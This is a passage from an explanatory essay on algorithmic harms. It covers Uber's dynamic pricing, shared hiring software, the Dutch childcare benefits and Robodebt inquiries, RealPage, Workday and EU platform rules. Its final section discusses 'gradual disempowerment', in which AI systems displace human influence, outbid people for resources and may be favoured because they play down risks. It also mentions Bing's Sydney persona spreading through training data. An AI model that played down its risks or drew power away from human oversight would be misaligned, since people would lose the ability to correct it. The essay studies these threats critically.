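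Uber also tended to take a larger share of expensive trips, so it could collect more money without changing its mean share per trip. Suppose one trip costs £10 and another costs £40. If Uber takes 25% of each, it gets £12.50. If it takes 10% of the cheap trip and 40% of the expensive one, its mean share is still 25%, but it gets £17.

The researchers estimate that the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on jobs rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. They had no usable figures for the year in between. They do not mention adjusting for inflation, so part of the rise may just reflect higher prices. If Uber keeps more from each hour of work, it would find it harder to argue that competition leaves it no choice about pay, though a full answer would require knowing its other costs.

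Uber rejected the findings, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025).

American data point to a similar gap between what customers pay and what drivers receive. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that collects ride-hailing records from drivers for use by labour organisers. Across 76,625 rides by 45 drivers, customers paid an average of $24.71, and drivers received $13.60 in base pay and $2.82 in tips. Base pay was about 55% of the customer's charge. The company may not keep all the rest, since some may go on fees. The averages cover 2017 to 2024 as a whole, so they cannot show whether a new pricing system made drivers worse off.

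### Predicting and contesting pay

Drivers told Binns and colleagues that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained statistical models on more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its distance and the time of day, and used them to predict pay in later years. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Models trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but models trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, far worse than always guessing the average.

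Other results make this apparent complete break hard to interpret. Models trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, and those trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips. If dynamic pricing had eliminated the old patterns, these models should have failed too. Part of the collapse may therefore come from changes in Uber's records or from unstable models. Models trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so pay was also predictable within the new system. Drivers may gradually learn the new patterns, though a single driver has far fewer trips to learn from than the models had.

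The study gives stronger evidence that drivers have few ways to contest their pay. After the change, Uber removed the passenger's fare from drivers' weekly reports and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. Since around the end of 2024, it has shown drivers its average share for each week, but not its share of each trip. One driver recalled that Uber had answered a complaint by saying that the driver had accepted the price by taking the trip after seeing it. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, concludes that workers on dynamic pay cannot meaningfully challenge how their income is set. Its report relies heavily on the same Oxford study, so it is not independent confirmation.

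Uber changed the pay rule for everyone, and drivers could accept the new rule or leave, which is close to what republicans mean by unchecked power. The study provides less evidence about how good the drivers' alternatives were. One driver said they had all agreed to the change "because we do not have any other option", but nobody measured what the 258 drivers could have earned elsewhere. The study also doesn't establish a lasting pay gap between the drivers who had gained and those who had lost, because their pay was starting to converge again when the records end in 2024.

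The pay figures also don't include the value of choosing one's own hours. Many app workers say they like this freedom, and a driver could reasonably accept lower pay for it. But drivers could already choose when to log on before 2023, and nothing in the study suggests that dynamic pricing gave them more flexibility to offset the lower pay.

### How every employer can reject the same person

Software may also affect drivers' search for other work. Many employers buy applicant-screening software from the same few companies. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, used the same screening service. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop. *Algorithmic Pluralism* describes it as a bottleneck, because people who repeatedly get bad results from similar software may lose access to many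 opportunities.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this:

ratio = observed rate of rejection by all systems ÷ rate expected if the systems were independent

Suppose three systems each reject 20% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, all three should reject the same 0.8% of applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three actually reject the same 6%, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5. Out of 10,000 applicants, 600 would then be rejected by all three systems instead of 80. Three identical systems with the same information would all reject the same 2,000 people, for a ratio of 25. Each system still rejects 20% in every case, so examining only one employer would not reveal the difference.

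A high ratio does not prove that shared software caused it. Employers may have the same prejudices, or they may all be right that someone is unqualified. For example, every law firm should turn down a would-be lawyer who has not passed the bar exam.

The researchers tested whether shared training data raises the ratio. They trained models on public records, including US census data, to predict outcomes such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same records generally failed on the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although the two sets of models were almost equally accurate. The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only groups could miss it.

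Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, image models built on the same pretrained model, CLIP, had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch. The results suggest one way people could end up with few alternatives. They cannot show that this happens in hiring, because a failure in these experiments was a wrong prediction about a record in a dataset.

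### Failures shared by commercial systems

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to nine commercial systems from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It compared three systems on each of 11 datasets. In every dataset, all three systems failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The table gives three examples, with expected rates and ratios calculated from the study's error rates.

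| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three systems | All three fail, expected | All three fail, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.65% | 12.9% | 4.9 |
| Emotions in faces (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.59% | 6.6% | 4.1 |
| Sentiment in text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.30% | 6.5% | 22 |

The ratio alone can mislead. It is highest for sentiment, but all three systems failed on about twice as large a share of the spoken commands as of the sentiment examples.

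Improvements to a system did little to reduce the failures it shared with both its competitors. On average, only 10% of the improvement was on cases that both competitors got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those the system could have improved on. In one dataset, Amazon's system fixed 78 of these cases but began to fail on 78 others that its competitors also got wrong.

Human experts can also fail on the same cases. The researchers compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results were more alike than the models'. Replacing software with human judgement would therefore not always give people more independent chances. But the similarity between results varied by skin tone only for the models. Both models failed together more often than expected on the darkest skin and slightly less often than expected on the lightest.

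These results bear on whether people have real alternatives, because a second medical opinion is of little use if it repeats the first one's mistake. But they concern errors on test data, and nobody followed the people in the images or recordings to see whether they lost anything.

### Real job applications

Data on real applicants became available with *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses records from pymetrics, a company that asks job applicants to play online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's current employees from other players, then used it to recommend some applicants and not others. The researchers assume that employers usually rejected applicants who were not recommended. The data cover about 3.4 million applicants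 to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022.

The models rejected 10% of the people who applied to four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten from all ten. At every number of applications, applicants were rejected from every position more often than they would have been if the rejections were independent of each other. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, so the 4% represents about 20 people. About 84% of applicants in the data applied to just one position.

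Part of the explanation is that some employers used exactly the same model, though few people applied to more than one of these employers. More often, different models assessed the same game results, because pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days and did not let the applicant replay the games during that time.

Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics data with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every employer was close to what would be expected if employers decided independently. The researchers therefore suggest that the excess of such rejections in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to centralised screening.

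The economists designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, but real applicants differ in ability, which weakens the comparison. Some real applicants would do worse than others everywhere even if each employer judged them separately. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent measure of ability, so they cannot tell how many of the people who failed everywhere would have done the jobs well.

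The researchers also asked what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They had pymetrics run its models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. Across all the models, each person would have received at least 52 recommendations. Since nobody applies for every job, the researchers then considered only positions connected to a person's actual applications through other applicants. In this analysis, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

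The results also differed by race. Under a US guideline, a selection process deserves scrutiny if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which passes this test. When each position was tested separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed for Black applicants, and these positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. About 60% of applicants had not reported their race, so the extent of the disparity is uncertain.

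These findings are relevant to the parts of Young's account about the narrowing of people's options and the threat to a whole social group. They do not show a lasting gap between positions, because the researchers did not know who eventually found a job, at these employers or anywhere else.

### When uniform rejection is wrong

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that rejecting the same people everywhere can be wrong even if each individual rejection is not. Suppose an employer interviews only people with purple shoelaces. This rule is arbitrary in the sense that it does not serve the employer's aims. (Republican theorists use "arbitrary" differently, for unchecked power.) Creel and Hellman think the employer is foolish but does not wrong the applicants, because it has no duty to them to pursue its own aims efficiently. The rule would wrong them if it discriminated by race or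 broke a promise.

When much of the job market applies the same rule, an applicant can lose a large share of the opportunities in an important part of life. A harm this serious needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, and even an accurate rule's benefit to employers may not be enough to justify severe exclusion. The problem is therefore more serious when more of the market uses the rule and when the opportunity is more important.

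The argument also applies to software that passes every fairness test for race and sex. The people it excludes may have nothing in common except how it scores them, as in the cases Naudts calls digital vulnerability. Creel and Hellman favour breaking up dominant vendors and adding some randomness to screening, so that different people get through at different employers.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that shared software need not leave more people without work. Suppose 100 people compete for 90 jobs at 90 companies. If every company uses the same ranking, the first hires the person at the top, the next hires the runner-up, and so on until all the jobs are filled. Ten people remain without work, just as they would if each company had its own ranking, though they may not be the same ten people.

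This is a strong reply to anyone who infers higher unemployment from a high ratio. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that an applicant gains much from passing the first stage but not getting the job. But even if they are right, there are still too few jobs, much as there is too little housing in Young's story of Sandy. Some applicants will go without a job no matter what they do, and the software helps determine which ones.

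It would be worse if the same ten people went without work every year. Hedden and Raghavan think this is no more likely with shared software, because any decent program would take account of new qualifications and recent performance. The system Bommasani and colleagues studied casts some doubt on this, because it scored people on games and stored the results for 330 days, during which a new qualification would not have changed them. But this is one vendor's design, and another vendor could let people try again sooner.

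Hedden and Raghavan also note that a single shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct. The pymetrics study supports this point, since researchers could compare results across employers only because one company held all the records. An individual employer usually cannot see that others have rejected the same person, and Toups and colleagues observe that no single decision-maker is currently responsible for such failures. Young treats the power to change a structure as a guide to responsibility, so the vendor should check how often its models reject the same people, and regulators should require it to do so.

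## Public inquiries and court cases about automated decisions

Inquiries and courts can also compare what many organisations did, though usually only after the harm is done. The largest inquiries into automated decisions concern welfare payments in the Netherlands and Australia.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare, and they pay the rest themselves. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and checks claims afterwards. For years, it held that parents who had not paid their full share had no right to any of the benefit.

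Suppose childcare cost €12,000 a year, the benefit covered €10,000, and a mother paid €1,900 of her €2,000 share. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €10,000 because she was €100 short.

According to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020), the authority treated parents as fraudsters from 2012 if they filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little. It stopped their benefits without giving reasons and regarded dual nationality as suspicious.

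Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the authority had used a self-learning risk model since 2013 to help choose whom to check, and that one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores but could not see why the model had flagged them. The repayment rule, which was separate from the model, made being selected ruinous.

Between 2004 and 2019, the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The article reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, while Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) puts the number at 3,104. Neither figure shows how many of these children would have stayed at home without the debts. The authority demanded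 €1,500 a month from one family, more than the mother earned. Fines raised the debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the couple's two daughters went into care.

Many office-holders helped sustain the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Parliament passed the benefits law without a general exception for hardship. In 2013, after news that Bulgarian gangs were claiming Dutch benefits, politicians demanded tougher checks, and the tax authority set up a team to pursue organised fraud. Officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. In 2017, an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019, so an official who demanded €10,000 from a parent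 could cite both the law and the court.

In 2020, a Dutch parliamentary committee concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part in wronging parents accused of childcare fraud (Dutch News, *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud*, 2020). A second inquiry, summarised in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, found in 2024 that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens, and also blamed a hardened political and social climate.

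The sanctions for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal were mostly political. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, but his party won the election two months later and he stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to bring charges, partly because the tax authority had immunity as part of the state. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, but the money stayed within the state.

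Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000 and can claim more for greater losses. By 2025, the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, but many were still waiting for a decision on their further losses. Money also cannot undo every harm. By early 2024, 722 families had asked for help over children in care, and children had returned home in only 23 cases.

### How Robodebt worked

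Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Its program applied the same fixed arithmetic to everyone and did not use machine learning.

Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures. The program divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person received a debt unless they proved that they had not under-reported.

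Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 between July and December, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights of the tax year. She correctly reports no income. The program averages her earnings over all 26 fortnights of the year, which gives A$500 a fortnight, and counts that amount as undeclared income. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the program calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight and a total debt of A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

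Before Robodebt, officials rarely used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the person's agreement and other evidence that their income was regular. Robodebt made averaging the default whenever someone did not supply better information.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, including by taking tax refunds and money from bank accounts. The court noted many documented deaths connected to the debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims.

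### How officials kept Robodebt going

The Department of Human Services ran the payments, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy and law. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) traces the idea to a compliance branch in Human Services, whose staff were under pressure to find savings. In June 2014, they wrote that the law already allowed averaging, but they had misread a provision that covered only specific circumstances. In Human Services' own tests that year, just over 95% of debts based on averaging differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand.

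Lawyers and policy staff in Social Services objected that the plan did not comply with the law. Human Services responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its brief to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister. The proposal went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 with an assurance that the way officials assessed income would not change, and the committee approved it.

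By the end of 2016, the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it was consistent with the law. A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging in individual appeals, but the departments kept using it for everyone else. The scheme ended in November 2019, two months after the government's chief legal adviser found aspects of it unlawful.

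Some of these people acted dishonestly, but others made honest mistakes. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) accepts that two of the officials who developed the plan sincerely saw no difference in principle between the old averaging and the new. It also reports that the proposal was one of 51 from the same portfolio. During the budget season, the cabinet committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and ministers relied on summaries and seldom looked at the attached documents.

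### Sanctions and compensation after Robodebt

The Robodebt Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to summon witnesses, reported in July 2023 and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It reversed that decision after hundreds of complaints and a finding that its head had a conflict of interest, as Monash Lens's *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* recounts.

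In March 2026, the commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager in Human Services, had told Social Services that the scheme would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson, a senior official in Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman. The commission referred neither to prosecutors, because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. Both had already retired.

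The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It found that he had been entitled to rely on his department, which had certified that the proposal needed no new law. A separate public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, was responsible for 12 of the breaches, including creating a culture that kept people from raising problems.

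The state refunded or cancelled the debts and paid victims about A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (The New Daily, 2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, and puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the lawsuit, the average payment would be about A$3,500. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who ask for an individual assessment can expect payment no earlier than mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

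The new settlement covers a claim of misfeasance in public office, which concerns officials who knowingly or recklessly misuse their power. The claim never went to trial, but the judge wrote that even if the lack of a legal basis was unclear in March 2015, it "certainly became clear by 2017".

### RealPage and rent pricing

In both welfare cases, the state ran the program. When many companies use the same vendor's software, courts have to decide whether to hold the vendor, its customers, or both responsible.

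RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on rents and occupancy, and that its software used this data to recommend higher rents to all of them. The department added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025.

The main claim relies on a law against agreements that restrain trade. Landlords need not have met or spoken. It may be enough that each knowingly shared data with the same vendor and used its recommendations, expecting competitors to do the same. This theory covers the vendor and the participating landlords. It probably does not cover landlords whose separate programs learn to charge high rents without shared data or any understanding between the owners, as happened between sellers in the pricing experiments.

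In November 2025, the Justice Department and RealPage agreed on a settlement, subject to court approval. RealPage would have to accept a monitor and stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. It could train its models on such data only if the data was at least 12 months old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and would pay no fine. By then, more than two dozen companies had agreed to pay over $141 million in total in a separate lawsuit by tenants.

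These terms change how the software works for every landlord who uses it, which damages paid by one landlord would not do. However, they do not reduce the housing shortage. A tenant like Young's Sandy might face somewhat lower rents and still find nothing near her job.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says its screening tools kept him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

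US discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday did not employ the people who rejected Mobley. But the law also covers agents who act on an employer's behalf. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could count as an agent if employers had delegated to its software the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. In May 2025, she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

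The case against Workday was still going on in mid-2026. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused in June to dismiss claims against the company. Workday had also argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply to it. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this "odd", since a company based in California would then seem to face the laws of every other state and country instead. These rulings let the case continue but do not decide whether the software discriminated.

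Mobley's theory does not require that anyone intended to discriminate. If a screening tool rejects a much larger share of older applicants without a good enough reason, the vendor may be liable along with the employers. Vendor liability suits shared software because the vendor is best placed to check results across employers.

However, the theory protects people only on grounds the law lists, such as race, age and disability. The applicants without purple shoelaces in Creel and Hellman's example would have no claim, even if every employer in the country rejected them.

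### The EU Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive sets duties in advance, whereas a court case begins after someone has suffered harm. EU governments adopted the directive in October 2024, with only Germany abstaining, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026). If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

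The directive also has rules for software:

- Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and the main factors those systems consider.
- They may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or try to predict whether they will join a union.
- A human being must make any decision to suspend or close an account.
- Workers can demand an explanation of important decisions and a human review, and the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks.
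- Platforms must review the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part.

Most of the software rules also protect self-employed people. The duty to review effects is especially relevant to penalties that no manager has noticed. Under this duty, a company could no longer avoid Pettit's charge of domination by never examining its software.

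None of these rules sets a minimum fee. The presumption of employment may do more to raise pay, because employees are entitled to the minimum wage in countries that have one, and that minimum would apply to all the apps in a city at once.

Platforms may still be able to distance themselves from their workers. In German food delivery, many couriers work for subcontractors. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) treat this as a structural problem and support a proposal from Germany's upper house to make platforms employ couriers directly. The subcontractors resemble the small factories in Young's example of the clothing trade.

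Only four of the 27 EU member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline to implement the law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). They were apparently Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, which are listed with *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli found that about half of the states without a law were debating one, while France was still drafting its bill. Late countries risk fines, and unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws.

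### Whether finding culprits is enough

The welfare cases can be read as showing that talk of agentless harm excuses guilty people. Robodebt supports this reading. Investigators with access to emails and witnesses could show who had removed which words and who had misled whom, even though the scheme may have looked like the work of a faceless system. Social Services would probably have insisted on a change in the law if Withnell had told the truth in 2015, and the scheme might have ended more than two years earlier if Wilson had done so in 2017.

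The opposite reading is that blaming individuals leaves in place the conditions that led to the harm. Monash Lens argues that senior officials on fixed-term contracts fear giving unwelcome advice, and that ministers can escape responsibility by saying that nobody advised them. It also says Morrison orchestrated the scheme, which goes beyond the evidence. The idea came from officials, and every departmental witness who spoke to the Anti-Corruption Commission about the matter denied that he had told them to avoid new legislation.

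The commission's own conclusions provide a better argument for this reading. It thought that with competent legal advice, the cabinet would very likely not have approved the scheme "without necessary legislative amendment, if at all". But parliament could have passed the amendment, and the woman who earned A$13,000 would then have received the same A$2,600 bill without any official needing to lie about it.

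Something similar happened in the Netherlands, where the highest court accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years. Some officials behaved badly, especially towards people with dual nationality, but the rule would have ruined families even if every official had been honest and unprejudiced. Wrongdoing by individuals therefore explains more of Robodebt than of the Dutch affair.

Dutch prosecutors brought no charges, and Australia's Royal Commission referred nobody to prosecutors, so the second reading is wrong to suggest that either country tried punishment and found it insufficient. But by February 2026, Australia had adopted the commission's recommendations on legal advice for budget proposals and on how departments respond to the Ombudsman. These reforms would make it harder to hide an unlawful scheme from the cabinet.

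Some proposals of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) are more relevant than others to preventing a harsh but lawful scheme. They call for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules and a clear route to review, and a body to audit such systems. After the inquiry, Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* warned that debt letters still explained little and that some decisions to suspend payments were still automated.

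The clearing of Morrison shows why Young's social connection model is useful alongside the liability model. If ministers have no time to read what they approve, a particular minister may be excused from blame. But all ministers, and the officials who plan the budget, then have a reason to change a process in which nobody has time to notice a proposal like this one.

### The cases under McKeown's typology

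McKeown calls an injustice pure if nobody could remedy it, avoidable if powerful agents fail to remedy it, and deliberate if they keep it going for their own benefit. The table applies her definitions to these cases, which she did not classify.

| Case | Who could have changed it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parliament, ministers, the tax authority and the Council of State | Avoidable |
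| Robodebt | Ministers and senior officials | Avoidable at first, arguably deliberate from 2017 |
| RealPage | The vendor and large landlords | Deliberate, if the allegations are true |
| Workday | The vendor and employers | Avoidable, if the allegations are true |
| App work in the EU | National governments and platforms | Avoidable |

None of the cases is a pure structural injustice, partly because inquiries and courts look for someone who could have acted differently and so would seldom examine a case in which no one could have.

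Robodebt is the hardest case to classify. The government wanted the savings and continued after clear warnings, which suggests a deliberate injustice. But some officials believed that the scheme was lawful, and the state lost a great deal of money. De Bernardi's doubt also applies, because an unlawful policy of a single government may not be a structural injustice. Young would probably call it a wrong by the state. The structural part is the position of people with irregular work and few savings, who depended on the benefit and were least able to contest a debt.

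In the RealPage case, the alleged purpose was to raise rents, which would benefit both the vendor and the landlords. Workday has no obvious interest in rejecting older applicants, so if its tools do so, the company more likely failed to check for the effect or correct it.

App work in the EU is avoidable because governments can set binding rules for every platform in their country, and they had more than two years to write the directive into national law.

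## Whether humanity could be disempowered without anyone choosing it

The inquiries and lawsuits all concerned harms that someone could have prevented. Some AI researchers forecast a much larger harm that might occur without anyone intending it and might be hard to stop. They call it gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., January 2025) sets out the argument, which does not require a sudden leap in what AI can do or an AI system that plots to seize power.

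### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that today's institutions serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people. People exert some of their influence explicitly, through voting, strikes and boycotts. The rest is implicit and easy to overlook. Firms need workers, so they pay wages, and workers spend those wages on what they want, so shops stock coffee without anyone having to demand it politically. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%.

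This is a modest claim, and Kulveit and colleagues add that they are not calling existing institutions just. Young could accept that the housing market would serve Sandy worse if no employer needed Sandy's work, even though she would deny that it serves Sandy well now.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. If AI can do almost any mental work better and more cheaply, there may be no other tasks for people to move on to. Companies would then gain a competitive advantage by replacing people. Suppose that, in variant B of the courier example, robots can deliver an order for $3 while the three apps still pay couriers $4.50. An app with 900 orders an hour that keeps its couriers spends $1,350 an hour more than a rival that switches to robots. It has no profit to spare, so it must switch too or close. The couriers lose their income.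 They also lose their means of protest, because logging off together at dinner time no longer stops deliveries.

Other pressures also favor replacing workers with AI. A company can copy an AI system, but it has to train every new worker. Minimum wages and payroll taxes apply only to people. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to make worthless, which would make AI more attractive even before it does the job better than people.

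Culture, including beliefs, customs and art, has always depended on people to pass it on. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write and spread material themselves, so a harmful ideology might outlast the people it ruins. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example of this kind of spread. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

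Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helps explain why governments extended schooling and political rights. Their closest real-world comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income from oil or a similar source and so has less need to respond to its citizens. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages might become similar. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but AI systems that reliably obeyed the government would not. The comparison with oil states shows a tendency at most, since Norway remained a democracy after it found oil.

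### How one loss could lead to another

The connections between these systems can work against people as well as protect them. Governments regulate companies and voters can replace governments, but companies can also influence legislation and public attitudes. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to do this, and companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same.

Even a sensible remedy may shift the problem from people's income to their political influence. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can afford to eat, but they rely on the state for money, and it no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think this would weaken one of the main reasons governments have listened to citizens.

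Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative version, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. For example, an economy might grow from 100 units a year, of which people decide how to use 90, to 1,000 units, of which people decide how to use 200 and AI systems direct the rest. People would control more than twice as much as before, but their share would have fallen from 90% to 20%. Neither GDP nor living standards would reveal the change. In the absolute version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

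"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring how much influence humans are losing to AI, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. It also suggests requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI delegates to represent them. But it concludes that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing disempowerment. Every limit on AI gives up some of AI's benefits, so companies have a reason to evade limits and countries have a reason not to adopt them.

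### Who would keep control

People who lose their wages may still own land, shares and the AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, raises this as the main objection to the argument's economic part. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to their owners and other owners, who are people. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax those wages. In the invented economy, a 50% tax on the 800 units that AI systems direct would give people another 400 and raise their share to 60%.

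Kulveit and colleagues say little about how AI systems would come to own property, so the objection exposes a gap in their argument. They would reply that the tax relies on a government that still serves its citizens. They also cite an essay by Millidge, who argues that ownership does not secure power when an economy changes quickly. English landowners, for example, were in a strong position at the start of the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

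Most people own little, however, so the objection leads to another worrying forecast. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that power will be concentrated among owners, executives and officials, and finds little reason to think they would lose it too. A few dozen people may control the leading companies and countries. If their AI systems are aligned, meaning they reliably do what people want, these leaders can ask for honest advice about the danger of losing power, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. The notes include a guess that this concentration of power is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power despite aligned AI.

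The same notes also try to construct a believable scenario for the universal loss. In this scenario, about 20 companies build advanced AI, hundreds more adapt it, and several rival blocs of countries compete. People who hand more control to AI get ahead of their neighbours. They adopt beliefs that justify doing so and come to prefer AI systems that play down the risks. Cautious people keep their influence for a while but become a shrinking minority. Whether a few people or nobody would end up in control may therefore depend on how many companies and countries can build advanced AI.

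Some critics deny that handing over decisions would be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI system might give them more of what they want than they could get by deciding for themselves. Republican theorists would object to this as they object to a kind master. The disagreement is much smaller if people can take the decisions back, and Kulveit and colleagues mainly fear a loss that people cannot reverse.

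A gradual process would also leave time to respond, and people who could no longer meet their basic needs would have strong reason to act, but they would also need the ability to do so. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes institutions that delegate decisions to AI and then lose the expertise they would need to contest them. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These figures follow from the equations Sahoo chose, so the simulation illustrates how such a decline might work but is not evidence of how fast it would happen.

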